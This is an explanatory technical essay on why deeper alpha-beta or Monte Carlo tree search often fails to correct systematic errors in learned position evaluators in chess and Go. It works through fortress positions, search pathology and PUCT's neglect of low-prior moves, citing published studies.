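# Whether deeper search corrects systematic blind spots in learned position evaluators

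## How a game program combines an evaluator with search

Programs that play chess, Go and similar board games choose their moves with two components. An evaluator takes a position and returns a score for it without looking ahead. A search plays out possible continuations, applies the evaluator to the positions it reaches, and carries the scores back to the position on the board. The search contributes a great deal: Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, put AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game program, about 1,000 Elo points lower when it simply plays the move its network prefers. (Elo is the rating scale of competitive chess. A lead of 400 points corresponds to an expected score of about 91 percent.)

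More search reliably makes programs stronger, so one might expect it to correct the evaluator's mistakes too. The survey *Computer Chess and Search* called the playoff of the 1980 world computer championship perhaps the best evidence at the time that depth more than makes up for missing knowledge. In that playoff, Belle, a machine with special hardware for chess, beat the more selective program Chaos.

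A position that the Penrose Institute published in March 2017 does not fit that expectation. White has a king and four pawns against a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, yet the game is a draw. ChessBase's *a chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017) explains that Black can move only the bishops, which all travel on dark squares, so White can move the king around on light squares for as long as necessary. Chess players call such a defence a fortress. In zenpawn's forum thread *Penrose Puzzle*, Dann Corbit posted the output of an engine that searched the position. At a depth of 17 plies (a ply is one move by one player), it had examined about 156,000 positions and scored White at −27.98, or about 28 pawns behind. At 63 plies, after eleven and a half minutes and 592 million positions, the score was still −27.98.

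Such cases still occur with stronger engines and longer searches. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, describe a drawn tournament game in which Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, evaluated the game at +7 in its own favor after searching 11 billion positions. Its evaluation stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves.

### What an evaluator returns

Programmers wrote the early evaluators by hand, and chess engines used hand-written evaluators for decades. According to *Chess AI* (2021), Stockfish up to version 11 scored positions with fixed code for concepts such as where the pieces stand, how active they are and whether the game has reached the endgame. The output is one number, measured in pawns or hundredths of a pawn (centipawns). This number is not a probability, although Monroe and Chalmers equate a Stockfish score of +3 with a winning chance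 of roughly 99 percent or more.

Stockfish 12 introduced a small neural network called an NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), a type Nasu invented in 2018 for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. The network has four layers. Its inputs record where the pieces stand in relation to the kings, and its output is a single number. Stockfish's developers trained it to predict the score that the hand-written evaluator would give after a moderately deep search, which is why *Chess AI* likens it to a multiplier of search depth. Although the network runs at about half the speed of the old code, Stockfish 12 is roughly 130 Elo stronger than Stockfish 11, according to *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026). But a network trained this way also learns any errors that remain in the scores after the search.

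AlphaZero and its open-source successors, among them Leela Chess Zero in chess and KataGo in Go, use a larger network with two outputs. Zahavy and colleagues write it as (p, v) = f(s), where s is the position. The value v estimates the expected result on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, with 0 for a draw. The policy p gives each move a probability, called its prior, before any search has taken place. The program trains the network on games against itself, adjusting v towards the actual result of each game and p towards the moves that the search examined most. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes the same design for KataGo. Such a network can therefore give a position the wrong value, or give the right move such a low prior that the search hardly examines it.

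### Alpha-beta search

Most chess engines, Stockfish included, use some form of alpha-beta search, which rests on a simpler procedure called minimax. To look d plies ahead, minimax generates every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on down to depth d, and applies the evaluator E to the positions at the bottom. Then it works backwards. Where the program's side is to move, it takes the highest value among the successors, and where the opponent is to move, the lowest. If each score takes the viewpoint of the player to move, one formula covers both cases:

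V(s, d) = the maximum, over all legal moves, of −V(s′, d − 1), with V(s, 0) = E(s)

Here s′ is the position after the move. Passing values upwards like this is the backup.

Alpha-beta reaches the same answer as minimax with less work. Suppose the program has established that move A guarantees it +1. It turns to move B and finds that the opponent's first reply leads to −2. B can now be worth at most −2, so the search drops it without examining the other replies. ("Alpha" and "beta" are the bounds used in these comparisons, the scores each side can already secure elsewhere.) The saving depends on trying good moves early. With 20 legal moves per position, Monroe and Chalmers's rough average for chess, a six-ply minimax search evaluates 64 million final positions, while alpha-beta with ideal move ordering evaluates about 16,000.

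Engines search to depth 1, then depth 2, and so on, using each result to improve the order in which the next search tries moves. The lines of Corbit's output are successive searches of this kind. Engines also follow captures a little beyond the nominal depth, because a count of material halfway through an exchange means little. The search still returns the evaluator's score for a single position, the one at the end of the line it takes to be best play for both sides, unless that line ends in a result fixed by the rules.

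### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero and KataGo grow a search tree unevenly, usually adding one position at a time. Each pass down the tree is called a visit and has three steps.

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves already in the tree until it arrives at a position that is new.
2. The network evaluates the new position and returns a value v and priors for the moves available there.
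3. The program adds v to the running total of every move along the path, reversing the sign wherever the other player was to move, and raises each of those moves' visit counts by one.

The choice of moves in the first step follows a rule called PUCT. In the form that Zahavy and colleagues give, the program picks the move a with the largest value of

Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where U(s, a) = C(s) · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

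- Q(s, a) is the average value of all visits that have passed through move a in position s.
- P(s, a) is the prior of move a.
- N(s) is the number of visits to position s, and N(s, a) the number that went on through move a.
- C(s) sets the weight of exploration. It equals log((1 + N(s) + c_base) / c_base) + c_init, with two constants that the programmer chooses, and it grows slowly as visits accumulate.

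Q is higher for moves that have done well so far, and U is higher for moves with a high prior and few visits. In a position with 100 visits and C = 1.25, suppose one move has a prior of 0.5, 60 visits and an average value of 0.10, which gives U ≈ 0.10 and a sum of about 0.20. Another has a prior of 0.2, 9 visits and an average of 0, so its U and its sum are both 0.25. The search visits the second move next, although its average is worse. Because the prior multiplies the whole of U, a move with a very low prior can go unvisited for a very long time.

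When the search has used its allotted visits, the program chooses a move by visit count rather than by Q. AlphaZero in match play takes the most visited move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes KataGo as drawing a move at random, with more visited moves more likely to be drawn and a temperature setting controlling how strongly the draw favours the most visited one. The backup also differs from alpha-beta's, because Q is an average over everything the search has examined below a move rather than the score of a single final position.

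### Why depth and visits do not convert

Depth measures how far ahead an alpha-beta search looks, and visits count how many times a Monte Carlo search has gone down its tree. Neither can be converted into the other, because a thousand visits may follow one line for thirty plies and evaluate a neighbouring move only once. Depth is also nominal, since modern engines search unpromising moves less deeply and reuse stored results for positions they have met before. Without these shortcuts, no engine would reach 63 plies in eleven minutes.

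Evaluators also differ in speed and accuracy, with Leela's network slower but more accurate than Stockfish's. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) found that Stockfish with NNUE needed about 81,000 positions per search to match Leela's playing strength in the setting used there. A finding that ten million visits fail to correct an error in a Go program therefore can't be used to estimate how deep an alpha-beta engine would have to search.

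### The horizon and the positions that the rules decide

Every search stops at a limit, called the horizon, where the evaluator's score has to substitute for the rest of the game. This often works because the position at the horizon is easier to judge than the one on the board. *Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) gives the example of a well-known bishop sacrifice. Material is level at the start and the evaluator's score indicates little, but a few plies later White has either won material or given checkmate, which almost any evaluator scores correctly.

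Some positions need no evaluator because the rules fix their value. Checkmate is a loss for the player in check, and stalemate, where a player who is not in check has no legal move, is a draw. Programs put these values directly into the search tree. The alpha-beta code in UC Irvine's *ICS 180, Winter 1999* (1999) scores a win as a fixed value minus the number of plies needed to reach it, so the program prefers a quick win to a slow one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gives an example of how much a score can change once the search reaches an exact value. Stockfish scored a position at −6.37 for White at depth 12, then found a forced mate in eight moves for Black at depth 18. The mate takes fifteen plies, eight by Black and seven by White, so it was beyond the reach of the depth-12 search.

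Chess has two other draw rules that matter for fortresses. A player may claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time, or under the 50-move rule, once both sides have made 50 consecutive moves (100 plies) with no capture or pawn move. Neither rule corrected the score in the Penrose position. The move count there starts at zero, so the 50-move limit lies well beyond a 63-ply search, and Black can keep rearranging its three free bishops instead of repeating positions. The 50-move rule does affect the score nearer the limit. A contributor to the forum thread *Why don't engines consider the 50-move rule?* quotes a line of Stockfish's code that shrinks the evaluator's score in proportion to the count. When the count is at 90 plies, more than half the score remains, but the search needs only ten more plies to reach the draw and return 0.00.

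An endgame tablebase is a database, computed backwards from finished games, that lists the result under best play for every chess position with up to seven pieces, including kings and pawns. In one ending discussed on Lichess, the tablebase confirms that a bishop move is White's only way to draw, while Stockfish's evaluation remains uncertain. The Penrose position has 17 pieces, too many for any such table. However, H. G. Muller pointed out in zenpawn's thread that with everything else frozen, it amounts to three bishops against a king, and that a program given this information could build the table in about a tenth of a second. On that view, the engine had enough computing power but lacked the information that the frozen pieces would stay frozen.

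In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19, and a stone never moves once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it. An eye is an empty space that a group encloses. A group with two separate eyes is safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once. An eye is false if the opponent can force the owner to fill it by threatening the stones around it. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says the usual test for a false eye is whether the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it, but that this test fails for groups that form a loop. The game ends when both players pass in succession. Under the area rules Wu uses for KataGo, each player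 then scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround, and the second player receives compensation, typically 7.5 points. When a line in KataGo's search tree reaches the end of the game, the actual result replaces the network's estimate, but the capture of a large group can come long before the final pass and still be past the search horizon.

### Blind spots, scores and moves

A contributor to Flohr's thread *Does bounded rationality allow draw-traps against perfect-play-seeking agents?* pointed out that for any single position, someone can build an evaluator that scores it correctly, but no evaluator that fits into the world's storage scores every chess position correctly. How these errors affect search depends on how they are distributed. The error in a position s is E(s) − V*(s), where E(s) is the evaluator's score and V*(s) is the position's true value under best play,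 put on the evaluator's scale. Scattered errors have no common cause, and make the score too high in one position and too low in the next. A blind spot is an error of the same kind and direction across a whole class of positions.

Search has trouble correcting a blind spot when most moves from a position in the misjudged class lead to other positions in that class. Each bishop move in the Penrose position produces another position with the same trapped pieces and the same material. The evaluator therefore returns much the same wrong number wherever the search stops, and comparing more of these numbers adds no information.

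An engine can choose the right move even when its score is wrong. Corbit also ran the engine Komodo on the Penrose position. At two and three plies, Komodo chose to capture a rook, which frees Black's pieces and loses. By depth 5 it had settled on a king move that holds the draw, and at depth 15 it found that capturing the other rook allows mate in seven. Deeper search corrected the move, but the score drifted further from the truth, from about −29 to −33. In the discussion around Markoff's post in *Penrose Puzzle*, a contributor named Evert plausibly suggested that this happens because most moves that break a fortress lose quickly, so the loss falls within the search horizon even though the draw does not.

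The opposite failure also occurs, in which an engine's scores correctly identify the winning side but do not distinguish progress from aimless play. In *Detecting Fortresses in Chess*, Guid and Bratko (2012) had a 2006 version of the engine Rybka play king and rook against a lone king, an elementary win. When searching four plies or more, Rybka gave every winning position in this ending the same score, 4.92. It won every game at two plies, where the scores still varied, but at ten plies it failed to win 19 of 100 games within the 50-move limit.

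In other positions, the engine gets both the score and the move wrong. Friedel (2017), in *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)*, shows a chess study in which White is far behind and can draw only by giving up a bishop and then advancing its pawns until the whole board locks. Engines of the time chose other moves and lost. An evaluator that counts material scores the locked position as even worse for White than the study's initial position, so the search rejects the only move that draws.

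## What happens to a shared error when values are backed up the tree

How much a blind spot harms a search depends on how much of the tree it covers. The simplest case is an evaluator that makes the same error everywhere. Call the player to move at the root (the position being decided) Max, and the opponent Min. Scoring every position from Max's viewpoint makes the arithmetic simpler.

### The same error everywhere

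Suppose the evaluator overrates every position by the same amount b in Max's favour. Where Max is to move, the backup takes the highest of x₁ + b, x₂ + b and so on, where the x's are the scores without the error. The result is the highest x plus b. Where Min is to move, the result is the lowest x plus b. Each backup therefore passes the error on unchanged, and the root score is too high by b whether the search is 1 ply deep or 40. The error doesn't affect the choice of move, because every move's score contains the same b.

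Monte Carlo tree search behaves the same way. If every value in an average is too high by b, the average is too high by b. The error shifts the Q values of all moves equally, so it doesn't change which move PUCT selects, as long as the starting value for unvisited moves shifts too.

If the evaluator instead overrates by b whichever player is to move, the error at the root changes sign with each extra ply. The root value is b too high at even depths, where Max is to move at the horizon, and b too low at odd depths. The ranking of the moves stays the same.

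However, even a uniform error stops being uniform once the search reaches the end of a game, because the rules fix the scores of finished games. With b at half a pawn, a stalemate still scores exactly 0 while every unfinished line scores half a pawn too high, so the program will turn down a draw in a position where it is slightly worse.

### An error confined to one class

Now suppose the evaluator overrates only one class of positions by b, again in Max's favour, and scores everything else correctly. Raising some of the scores at the horizon by b cannot lower the root score or raise it by more than b, so the error at the root is between 0 and b.

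It can be 0 only if, whatever Max plays, Min can steer the game to a position outside the class, or to a result fixed by the rules, before the search stops. That position or result must also be worth no more to Max than the root's true value. If Max has any way of keeping the game inside the class up to the horizon, the search will back up an inflated score from there.

Search corrects the score when the player whom the evaluator underrates can force the game out of the class of misjudged positions within the horizon. In the bishop sacrifice that Klein describes, that player is the attacker, who needs only a few plies to win material or give mate. In a fortress it is the defender, who plans only to hold the position. The attacker could leave the fortress by giving up material, but those lines score worse for the attacker than shuffling pieces does, so the backup discards them and only the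 drawing rules can take the game out of the class.

Search can correct the choice of move without correcting the score. When all the reasonable moves lead into the class, their scores contain the same error b, so the comparison between them is sound. This is why Komodo could find the drawing king move in the Penrose position despite its wrong score. Search can choose the wrong move when some moves lead into the class and others don't, and b is larger than the true difference between them.

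In this example, Max can play move A, which enters a class of drawn positions that the evaluator scores at +6, or move B, which keeps a real advantage that the evaluator correctly scores at +1. The table shows how both moves score as the search deepens, first when Min cannot force the game out of the drawn class, then when Min can force a recognised draw nine plies after A.

| Search depth in plies | Score of A, no exit | Score of A, exit after nine plies | Score of B |
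|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6 | +6 | +1 |
| 9 | +6 | +6 | +1 |
| 10 | +6 | 0 | +1 |
| 40 | +6 | 0 | +1 |

When A scores +6, the program plays it and loses its advantage. The correction happens all at once at depth 10, with no sign of it in the scores at depths 1 to 9. If the evaluator had scored the drawn class at +0.5, the program would have chosen B from the start, even though A's score would still have been wrong.

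If the draw can come only from the 50-move rule and A is a capture, which resets the count to zero, the search has to reach 101 plies to find the draw. With three harmless pawn moves in reserve, Max could restart the count three times and delay the draw to around 400 plies. Fortresses of this kind occur in practice. In one that White creates by taking a queen, Guid and Bratko found that Rybka's score varied by no more than 0.06 pawns between depths 2 and 20.

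Monte Carlo tree search averages the values it backs up, so it responds more gradually than alpha-beta. Suppose that, on its scale from −1 to 1, the class scores 0.9 when the true value is 0, and B is worth 0.2. If a share p of the visits below A has reached positions with the correct value, A's average is 0.9 × (1 − p), which falls below B's only when p exceeds 7/9, or about 78 percent. Alpha-beta drops A as soon as it has worked out a complete defence. A Monte Carlo search that has found the same defence still needs enough new visits to outweigh the earlier ones. Because the program plays the most visited move, those early visits also favour A in the final choice.

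### Independent errors and shared errors

An error that varies from one position to the next behaves differently from a shared one. Suppose every position is either won or lost for Max, Max has two moves, and the evaluator has a 10 percent chance of getting each resulting position wrong.

If both moves lose, the search goes wrong when the evaluator mistakes either one for a win. With independent errors at a 10 percent rate, the chance of that is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent. If both moves win, the search goes wrong only when the evaluator is wrong about both, which happens 1 percent of the time. If the errors are fully shared, so that the evaluator is wrong about both positions or neither, the search goes wrong 10 percent of the time in either case, as often as the evaluator alone.

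The gap between 19 and 1 percent arises because taking a maximum selects errors in the chooser's favour and passes over the rest. This fits a 1986 result of Schrüfer's that Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko report in *Search versus Knowledge*. He found that an evaluator must hardly ever underrate the player to move if it is to avoid getting worse with depth. Underrating that player means overrating the opponent, who has just chosen the move leading to the position. For the same reason, the program favours moves into a class of positions that its evaluator overrates, whereas a class that it underrates does harm only when the right move leads into it, as in Friedel's study.

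Deeper search widens the difference between independent and shared errors. When Min has two replies to each of Max's two moves and all four resulting positions are lost, the search is misled only if the evaluator is wrong about both replies to the same move. With independent errors, the chance of this is 2.0 percent. After four plies, with 16 lost positions at the bottom, the chance of error falls to 0.08 percent. If all the positions are won, it is 3.6 percent after two plies and 0.5 percent after four. With fully shared errors, the chance of error remains 10 percent at every depth.

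This improvement depends on neighbouring positions having the same true value. If each of Min's choices is between one won and one lost position, a two-ply search is wrong 17 percent of the time, more often than the evaluator without search. This dependence underlies a long-running puzzle in the theory of game programs.

### Search pathology

Researchers call it search pathology, or lookahead pathology, when a deeper search leads to worse decisions. Beal (1999), in *The Nature of Minimax Search*, reprints an analysis from 1980 that was meant to show how much search improves an evaluator. Its model is a tree in which every position has m legal moves and is either won or lost, and the evaluator makes rare errors that are independent of one another. If k is the share of positions lost for the player to move, then keeping that share the same at every level requires k = (1 − k)^m, since a position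 is lost only if every move hands the opponent a win. To a good approximation, one ply of search multiplies the error rate by

m · k / (1 − k)

This factor is greater than 1 for any m of two or more. Beal gives values of 1.24 for two moves per position, 1.97 for ten and 2.37 for twenty. With twenty moves per position, an error rate of 0.1 percent grows to about 3 percent in four plies.

Beal called the result disappointing, since practical programs obviously gained from searching. Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, then showed the effect in a playable game invented by Judea Pearl. The board is a grid of squares, each randomly marked 1 or 0. One player cuts the board in half vertically and discards one half, the other does the same horizontally, and they alternate until a single square remains. If it is marked 1, the player who moved last wins. The evaluator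 counts the 1s left on the board, a sensible measure that becomes much more accurate towards the end of the game.

Nau calculated how often a search picks the winning half when the other half loses. Fifteen moves from the end, a one-ply search is right 58.8 percent of the time. Accuracy falls almost steadily with depth, to 50.1 percent at 13 plies, which is barely better than chance. At 14 plies, the search always picks the winning half.

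To find the cause, Nau kept the rules and the evaluator but changed how the board is filled. Each branch of the game tree now randomly receives +1 or −1, and a square is marked 1 if the branches leading to it add up to more than zero. Positions that share most of their history therefore tend to have similar values, as one would expect in chess, where one move seldom changes a position completely. In simulations of 3,200 such games, with 14 moves left, a one-ply search was right 87.7 percent of the time and a twelve-ply search 98.1 percent.

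Beal reached the same explanation independently. In Beal's second model, from 1982, some positions have successors that are all won or all lost. With 16 moves per position, search begins to reduce errors once about 30 percent of positions have uniform successors like these. Beal then counted such positions in the ending of king and pawn against king, for which complete results are available, and estimated that they make up 70 to 80 percent, depending on the pawn's file.

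Pearl doubted that neighbouring chess positions are similar enough to explain why search works, because a player who tries can ruin almost any position in one move. According to Sadikov and colleagues, he attributed the success of search to traps and blunders that end some lines early, so that positions just above them get reliable scores. *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* supports this view. In a pathological tree, the pathology disappears if each position ends the game with a probability above a certain threshold. Early endings and similarity between neighbouring positions are compatible explanations. A later synthesis by Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), *When is it better not to look ahead?*, identified three factors that make pathology worse: many moves per position, little similarity between neighbouring positions, and an evaluator that returns only a few distinct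 values.

This work bears less directly on blind spots than it may seem to, because its basic models assume independent errors. In those models, search is effective because neighbouring positions have similar true values. But positions with similar values usually look similar too, so an evaluator that misjudges one is likely to misjudge the next. In a fortress, nearly every sensible move keeps the draw, so the true values of neighbouring positions are almost identical. Under these models a fortress should therefore be easy for search, and only the shared errors make it hard.

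The same assumption limits an alternative to minimax that Nau tested in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited* (1983). The procedure rescales the evaluator's scores to lie between 0 and 1, treats them as probabilities of a forced win, and combines them as if they were probabilities of independent events. It avoided pathology in the games where minimax suffered from it, and did about as well as minimax elsewhere. But it would make the error from a blind spot worse. If Max has three moves into the same fortress and the evaluator gives each a 90 percent chance of winning, the procedure treats this repeated error as three independent chances to win and raises the probability to 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9 percent.

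### The bias that search adds by itself

A search can produce biased scores even when the evaluator has no overall bias. Sadikov and colleagues examined this in the king and rook against king ending, using a database that gives the exact number of moves to mate for each of its 28,056 positions. They added random errors to these numbers, equally likely to be too high or too low, and then ran minimax searches of up to 32 plies on the corrupted values. White was trying to mate, so White picked the lowest number.

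The search left accuracy about the same or slightly better when the initial errors were small, and reduced it when they were large. Almost all the remaining inaccuracy was in one direction, with the program predicting mate sooner than it could really come. Most of this bias appeared in the first two plies.

This bias arises from choosing the lowest of several noisy scores. If two moves are equally good and their scores contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one move, the lower score is on average 0.56 moves too low. With ten equally good moves, the lowest score is about 1.54 moves too low. Black chooses the highest score one level up, but this does not undo the bias because nearly all the scores are already too low.

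Because the bias was about the same for every position, it acted like the constant b and did not change the order of the moves. Once Sadikov and colleagues subtracted it, the remaining error fell sharply with depth for all but the worst evaluators and then levelled off. When they played out all 25,233 won positions against a perfect defender, White likewise wasted fewer moves as the search deepened, up to a limit set by the initial error. With initial errors of five moves or more, White could not force mate within the allowed 50 moves at any search depth. The three researchers returned to the subject, using the same ending, in *Bias and pathology in minimax search* (2005).

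So even an evaluator with no blind spot can produce scores that drift from the truth while its moves improve. Taking the lowest of several independent scores also narrows their spread, to about 0.83 of its original size for two equal moves, which helps to explain why the corrected error falls. If the two moves share the same error, their scores are identical, so taking the lower one produces neither the shift nor the narrowing. The experiment could not show this because its errors were independent by design. It also covered only one type of ending, with no boundary between a class of positions that the evaluator misjudges and one that it scores correctly.

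### When averaging makes more visits harmful

Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, asked whether Monte Carlo tree search can get worse with more effort as well. They studied UCT, an older version of the method than the one in AlphaZero, which has no priors. It picks the move with the largest value of

Q(s, a) + c · √(log N(s) / N(s, a))

where c sets the weight of exploration. Their test games are artificial trees in which every position is won or lost. A player in a winning position always has at least one move that keeps the win, and each of the other moves throws it away with probability γ, the critical rate. At γ = 0 no move is ever a mistake, and at γ = 1 only one move is ever right.

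To see how realistic high critical rates are, they sampled positions from random and well-played chess games, using the sign of a 20-ply Stockfish score in place of the true result. The critical rate was above 0.9 in roughly 40 to 50 percent of the positions. This method ignores draws, so a fortress that Stockfish scores at +6 would count as a win. For the evaluator, they drew random scores from the distributions of Stockfish's scores for winning and losing chess positions. They then ran UCT with between 10 and 100,000 visits on 500 games for each combination of settings.

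At γ = 1, more visits led to worse decisions regardless of the exploration weight, the number of moves per position or the source of the scores. At γ = 0.9, this happened mainly with many moves per position and a high exploration weight, and at γ = 0.5 the effect almost disappeared. Alpha-beta's decisions also got worse with more search in these games, especially when γ was 0.7 or higher.

Nguyen and Ramanujan also proved that UCT can deteriorate with an evaluator that makes no errors. At γ = 1, with a budget of N visits, this happens whenever c is at least √(N³ / (2 log N)), a weight so large that the search spreads its visits evenly over the tree. In a tree with two moves per position, Max's right move leads to a won position and the wrong move to a lost one, so the shares of positions won for Max differ by 100 percentage points. One ply further on, the shares are 100 and 50 percent, then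 50 and 25 percent, then 75 and 62.5 percent. The gap halves with every ply, and after ten it is about a tenth of a percentage point. A minimax backup would still separate the two moves perfectly, but an average over an evenly grown tree consists mostly of the deepest positions, where hardly any difference remains.

That proof needs far more exploration than any sensible program would use, although the experiments showed the effect at much lower exploration weights. AlphaZero and KataGo also use priors that concentrate visits on a few moves instead of spreading them evenly. Nguyen and Ramanujan saw few signs of pathology when they ran UCT on Pearl's original type of game, and they left open whether it occurs in real games. The proof still shows that extra visits can do harm.

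### What convergence in the limit guarantees

Kocsis and Szepesvári proved in 2006 that UCT identifies the best move in the limit, as the number of visits grows without bound. When the search stops visiting a move, that move's exploration term keeps growing, because log N(s) increases while N(s, a) stays fixed, so the search must eventually return to it. In a finite game, the tree therefore eventually includes every line up to its final result. Each evaluator score enters the averages only once, when the search adds the position, and its weight shrinks towards zero as visits accumulate. In the limit, the averages depend only on the actual results of finished games, so the evaluator's blind spots no longer affect the choice of move.

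Alpha-beta has a stronger guarantee because it becomes exact at a finite depth, once every line has reached a result fixed by the rules. In a fortress with the 50-move count at zero, the earliest such depth is 100 plies if neither side repeats positions. With 20 moves per position and ideal move ordering, a search to that depth would evaluate roughly 10⁶⁵ positions, though an engine that recognises positions it has already searched would need fewer.

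In both cases the guarantee comes from the rules of the game and would hold even if the evaluator returned random numbers, so it gives no information about how good the decision is after a million visits, or after a billion. According to Nguyen and Ramanujan, Coquelin and Munos showed in 2007 that the time UCT needs to converge grows, in the worst case, faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree. The search also may not improve steadily before it converges. In Pearl's game, it is at its worst at 13 plies and perfect at 14. With PUCT, a move whose prior is exactly zero never receives an exploration bonus.

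## Which moves the search examines and how slowly it returns to neglected ones

A search can correct an evaluator's error only if it examines the moves that expose the error. Real programs spend most of their effort on a few moves, which they pick with the help of the same network or evaluator that makes the error. A blind spot can survive a long search because the program spends almost no effort on the refutation, the reply that shows why a line fails.

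### How long PUCT leaves a move alone

For a Monte Carlo search with PUCT, a short calculation shows how little attention a move can get. Replace C(s) with a constant c, and suppose that one move has received nearly all of the N visits so far. Another move has the prior P and a value lower by D. The favoured move's own exploration term is negligible by then, at most about c/√N, so the search turns to the other move only when that move's exploration term makes up the gap:

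c · P · √N / (1 + n) > D

Here n is the number of visits the neglected move already has. Before the first visit n is 0, so the first visit comes when N reaches about

(D / (c · P))²

Each visit then lowers the move's exploration term, and N has to grow before the search returns. Solving for n, and dropping the 1 because it matters little once n is large, gives a total of about

c · P · √N / D

visits out of N.

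*Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill et al., 2020) derives a more general version of this result. A move's share of the visits approaches λ · P / (α − q), where q is the move's average value, λ shrinks roughly as c/√N, and α is the number that makes the shares add up to 1. In a long search α lies just above the best move's average, so for a clearly inferior move α − q is close to D, and multiplying the share by N gives the count above. The shares approach these values because the moves' sums Q + U approach each other as the search goes on, as *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) illustrates.

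The table uses c = 1 and D = 0.5. On the scale from −1 to 1, a gap of 0.5 is the difference between an even game and an expected score of 75 percent.

| Prior of the neglected move | First visit after about | Visits out of 1 million | Visits out of 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 20 | 200 |
| 0.001 | 250,000 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.0001 | 25 million | 0 | 2 |

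If a move's prior is ten times lower, the search takes a hundred times longer to visit it. A search four times as long gives the move only twice as many visits, so its share of the visits keeps shrinking. By the end of a search of 100 million visits, a move with a prior of 0.001 receives one visit in five million.

This calculation is simplified, and it holds only while the evaluator keeps underrating the move. If the network correctly rates the resulting position as good on the first visit, the search soon gives the move most of its visits. A low prior alone therefore only delays the move's discovery. The move stays neglected only if the network also misjudges the positions that follow it.

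### Several neglected moves in a row

Many refutations need more than one unexpected move. Suppose a defence consists of several moves that each have a prior of 0.05 and look worse by 0.5. Suppose also that the opponent's replies in between are the network's preferred moves, so they get nearly all the visits at their turn. With c = 1, the search first tries the first neglected move after 100 visits.

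The second neglected move also needs 100 visits to the position in which it is available. All of these must pass through the first neglected move, which receives only 0.1 × √N of the N visits at the root, so N must reach 1 million. Reaching a third neglected move requires a million visits through the first, which raises N to 10¹⁴, or about three years of search at a million visits per second.

In general, if reaching k neglected moves in a row takes N_k visits, reaching k + 1 takes 100 · N_k², so the number of digits in the visit count roughly doubles with each further move. A search that divided its visits in proportion to the priors would reach the third move after about 8,000 visits (20 × 20 × 20). PUCT takes much longer because it also weighs the moves' estimated values, which in a blind spot stay low until the search has played out the whole defence.

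### How real programs differ from the calculation

The calculation leaves out the growth of C(s) during the search. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced AlphaZero's successor MuZero, gives the constants as c_init = 1.25 and c_base = 19,652. With these values, the move with a prior of 0.001 gets its first visit after about 43,000 visits instead of 250,000, and has about 200 visits out of 100 million instead of 20. The effect is larger for the chain of neglected moves, where the three thresholds fall from 100, a million and 10¹⁴ to about 64, 59,000 and 2 billion. For comparison, Go programs still misplay some positions with loop-shaped groups after a billion visits.

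The timing of the first visit also depends on the scale of the values. MuZero uses values between 0 and 1 in two-player games, which makes every gap half as large as on a scale from −1 to 1. If c is constant, halving the gap means the first visit comes after a quarter as many simulations.

A move without visits has no average, so programmers also have to choose a starting value, which sets the gap to the favoured move before the first visit. According to Wu, KataGo starts from the parent position's value and subtracts at most 0.2, and its exploration weight is a constant 1.1. If the parent's value is close to the favoured move's, a move with a prior of 0.001 then gets its first visit after about 33,000 visits to the parent. Once that visit returns the network's own low value, the larger gap applies and further visits come at the slower rate.

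Other programs give unvisited moves a much lower initial value. *Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (2019) describes one that treats every unvisited move as a loss (−1). In an even position with c = 1, this would delay the first visit to a move with a prior of 0.001 until the position had received a million visits. The program's developers had found that treating unvisited moves as draws often made the search explore too widely, especially in bad positions, where an untried move then looked better than those already examined.

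Random noise in the priors can make the search examine a neglected move sooner. The Crazyhouse program takes 25 percent of each prior at the root from noise. If the noise assigns 3 percent to a move whose prior was 0.001, the mixed prior is about 0.008, and with c = 1 and D = 0.5 the first visit comes after about 3,700 visits. But MuZero adds noise only at the root, according to *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020). An opponent's refutation of the program's move is always at least one ply below the root, so the noise does not change its prior.

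The noise is most useful in training, because neglect can otherwise reinforce itself. In its training games, AlphaZero used 800 visits to choose each move. With c = 1 and D = 0.5, a candidate move needs a prior of about 1.8 percent to receive even one of them. Grill and colleagues point out that the network learns its priors from these visit counts, so it gets no evidence for raising the prior of a move that only a much longer search would visit.

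### Proved worst cases

Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, constructed a tree in which UCT keeps neglecting the best path. At each step, a single player chooses whether to stay on the path or leave it. If the path has 20 steps, leaving at the first gives a reward of 0.95, leaving at the second gives 0.90, and so on down to 0 at the last. The player receives 1 only by staying on the path for all 20 steps. Until the search first reaches the end, staying on the path looks worse at every step than leaving it.

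UCT's exploration term grows only with √log N, so raising a neglected move to n visits takes about e^(n·D²/c²) visits in total. With c = 1 and D = 0.5, that is about 70 billion visits for n = 100. On a path with many such steps, each step's requirement becomes the exponent in the next, so the time UCT needs grows as a tower of exponentials. *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) calls PUCT's faster-growing √N term a heuristic departure from the theory behind UCT. The √N term helps in this tree, but not nearly enough.

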